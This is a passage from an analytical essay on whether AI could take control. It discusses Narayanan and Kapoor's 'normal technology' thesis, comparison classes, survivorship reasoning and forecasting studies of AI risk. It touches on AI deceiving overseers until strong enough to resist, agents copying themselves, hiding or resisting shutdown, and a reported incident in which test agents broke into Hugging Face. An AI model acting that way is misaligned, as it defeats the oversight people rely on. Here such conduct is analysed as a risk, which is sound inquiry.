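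The speed of generative AI's adoption seems to count against Narayanan and Kapoor. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had adopted it, whereas personal computers reached only 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each technology. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) likewise describes people adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. Normal adoption is some evidence against sudden upheaval, but gradual disempowerment would probably look normal too.

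In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can stop those capabilities from turning into dangerous power by limiting what a system can access, monitoring it, and making its actions reversible.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the paperclip story, someone sends a robot to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with a factory. But a cleverer system might pretend to be well behaved until it had enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to catch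 the deception.

This is a good account of how a careful hospital would adopt software, but it fits an AI company's own laboratory less well. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the company wasn't planning to release the model mainly responsible.

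The essay leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor say needs separate analysis, and this is a large gap in a case against takeover. They also expect market forces to do much to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI would make too many costly mistakes. Markets have this effect when a firm pays for its own errors, but the Post Office made subpostmasters pay for errors in its Horizon software. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies neglect safety when somebody else bears the cost, and they want regulators to make the companies bear it.

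Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to worsen inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power unless people act, and they consider these dangers more important than a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues worry about similar harms, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

### What the two authors have said since

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to a claim they called very weak: a long chain of causes links an improvement in AI to its effects on society, so people have many chances to intervene. They said this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it.

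In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity. The introduction to his slides gives recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, as an example of a possible cause. He added that he wasn't very worried about it.

By November he was helping to set up an organisation that will test, among other things, whether it is happening. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think it is improving much faster at tasks where success is easy to verify than at open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. That result applies only to one year's agents, and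 the three plan to repeat the test regularly with newer ones.

In 2026, Narayanan conceded a little more than the guide did, and his position is easier to test. He would have to reconsider the framework if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

### What is AI most like?

People often judge something new by what happened in a set of similar cases, called a comparison class. Whether it seems reasonable to doubt that AI could take control depends largely on which comparison class they choose.

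| Comparison class | What happened | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, cars and the internet | They changed society but never ruled it | None of them could make plans |
| Humans arriving on a new continent | Many large mammals died out | The mammals didn't design the humans |
| Predictions that humanity would die out | All were wrong | Nobody would be left to record a correct one |

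Suppose a takeover is impossible if AI resembles electricity and has a 50% chance if it resembles a cleverer species. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the species comparison is right should put the risk at 10%. If they think the chance is 1%, they should put the risk at 0.5%. To put the risk at 0.1%, they would have to be 99.8% sure that AI isn't like a cleverer species. The history of electricity can't justify that much confidence, because it doesn't show whether AI is like electricity.

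She could fairly reply that the 50% is far too high. AI differs from the humans who hunted mammoths because developers build it to be useful to people and test it first. It is therefore easy to defend doubting that a takeover is *likely*, but near-certainty that it won't happen requires a much stronger argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that catastrophic AI risk has no useful comparison class, and that estimates of its probability are only personal judgements. If they are right, doubters can't use the record of past technologies to show that the risk is tiny, and believers can't use the extinction of the mammoths to show that it is large. The essay's historical examples are better evidence of how fast people will adopt AI than of how large the risk is.

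*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, criticizes it for inferring that AI is continuous with earlier technologies from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually. The journalist Derek Thompson observes that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. He thinks the most urgent arguments about AI policy are really about whether AI is a normal technology.

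Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, objects to calling some risks speculative and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example tends to support this objection, since astronomers responded to the risk by measuring more carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI's risks, but they oppose drastic restrictions that would be justified only if the danger turned out to be real.

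### What survivors can't observe

Doubters sometimes point out that people have always predicted the end of humanity and have always been wrong. This is true, but it would also be true in a very dangerous world, because no one would be left to notice if a prediction had been right.

If 1,000 worlds each faced a 1% risk of human extinction per century and another 1,000 faced a 50% risk, about 990 of the first group and 500 of the second would still have people after a hundred years. Historians in all 1,490 could truthfully write that every prediction of extinction so far had failed.

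Survival may still be weak evidence of safety. About 66% of the worlds with survivors are the safer kind, so a survivor who started out 50% confident that she lived in a safer world might become slightly more confident. Some philosophers reject this inference because she could not have observed anything other than survival.

The argument applies only to extinction. People would have noticed Ehrlich's famine, and they would survive many kinds of takeover, so doubters can fairly point out that no AI has taken over a country. But capable AI agents, like the new dam, still have too short a record to be very reassuring.

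### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes a project from April and May 2023 that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events.

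The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the median sceptic saw a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant saw a 25% chance. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the danger.

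Field suspected that many doubters don't know the arguments. That can't explain this disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed about how capable AI would become.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
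| Chance that AI has one of several severe effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a takeover that left most people alive and comfortable wouldn't count. The question about displacement is closer to the subject of control. The median sceptic expected AI to become the main force in the world eventually, but about four centuries later than the median worried participant did. These sceptics mostly doubted that AI would take charge soon or that it would quickly kill everyone, but they didn't find the idea of AI in charge absurd.

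But the displacement question is ambiguous. In a comment on the results, Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, asked whether the question covered people who chose to defer to AI advisers that truly served them.

Much of the disagreement came from different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group thought of species that died out when humans arrived. Worried participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Even so, many sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

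Twenty-two people can't represent everyone who has studied the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the worried specialists, and that movement takes AI risk unusually seriously. The failure to agree isn't very surprising. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a paper about researchers who had worked with their opponents, found that only about 34% reported a clear change of belief, while 24% reported none and about 41% gave more complicated answers.

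### How forecasts of AI progress fared

A year before that project, the institute asked 169 specialists and superforecasters to predict events in several fields, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares 38 of their predictions with what happened. The table shows how likely the forecasters thought it was that AI would achieve results it later achieved.

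| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Many of the superforecasters must have thought it close to absurd that an AI would win an Olympiad gold by 2025. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did.

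These errors are a reason to distrust sceptics who rely on AI progressing slowly, but a weaker reason to distrust low estimates of catastrophe. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy was almost unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI was. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

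The institute now regularly surveys a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

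Over the previous nine months, both groups had also raised their expectations of AI's impact, superforecasters by more. They thought it 80% likely that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at a reasonable cost. As of 2026, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050, if it happened at all, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

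About 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. These questions weren't about takeover, and someone who expects a good outcome can still see a small chance of a terrible one.

### Which part of the argument divides people?

In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used AI models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs.

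For these pairs, the models looked for basic disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers resolved all the others. The table compares what speakers talked about with what they disagreed about. Definitions make up the rest.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
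| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote *AI Risk Skepticism*, is typical. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy compares permanently controlling a superintelligent system to building a perpetual motion machine and thinks people would get no second chance after a failure.

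Koçak and colleagues describe the main division between optimists and pessimists as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to think AI's makers can anticipate its behaviour, while pessimists expect it to develop abilities and faults that nobody foresaw. Field draws a similar division between seeing AI as a controllable tool and seeing it as an uncontrollable agent.

The podcast's guests aren't a representative sample, and some of the interviews date from 2018. Ten speakers argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which was easier to believe then. The study also covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be why they held their views. Across all AI topics, three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise that the models had to infer. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about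 196, but their check didn't cover every later step of the analysis.

If the results are right, they are mildly encouraging, because evidence can settle disputes about causes and forecasts more easily than disputes about values. The 2023 project suggests, however, that argument alone may not be enough.

### What should change people's minds?

An observation should change someone's mind about whether AI could take control if it is more likely under one view than the other. Another record exam score by an AI should have little effect, because many people on both sides expect AI to keep improving.

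| Should make a doubter more worried | Should make a believer less worried |
|---|---|
| Agents that passed their safety tests copy themselves, hide from people or resist shutdown in ordinary use | Capable agents spread widely for years, and people who search hard for such behaviour don't find it |
| AI agents do open-ended research that experts accept, and progress speeds up as a result | Experts keep rejecting such research even as AI improves at other tasks |
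| Hospitals, banks and armies drop human checks and find that they can't take the work back | They can stop using an AI system for weeks and manage without it |
| AI clearly beats teams of trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests | Trained people with simple tools keep up |

The last row comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that people will keep up. Whether they will keep up in forecasting is already in dispute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says that a summary of one survey overstated superforecasters' confidence that AI would soon beat them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter. Even if AI clearly beat people at forecasting, that would be only indirect evidence about takeover, because a system can predict elections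 without being able to control anything.

Sceptics in the 2023 project said that demonstrations would sway them more than theory. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how much the answer to a useful question might change a sceptic's estimate. The sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of some alarming event at 20%. Her estimate of catastrophe rises to about 3.4% if the event happens and falls to about 0.4% if it doesn't. After the event, she would still think catastrophe unlikely, but more than three times as likely as before.

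A dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, so people who believe AI could take control have difficulty interpreting good behavior. But anyone who would be alarmed if a system failed a test should be at least slightly reassured if it passed, provided the test could have caught a dangerous system. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is secretly dangerous. If a test would catch half of all dangerous models and never flag a safe one, a pass should lower that estimate to about 18%. If it would catch only one in ten, a pass should lower it only to about 28%.

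Doubters can make a similar mistake by finding a new excuse for every incident. Someone who dismisses the Hugging Face break-in because the agents did it only to pass a test should decide now what kind of incident she would take seriously.
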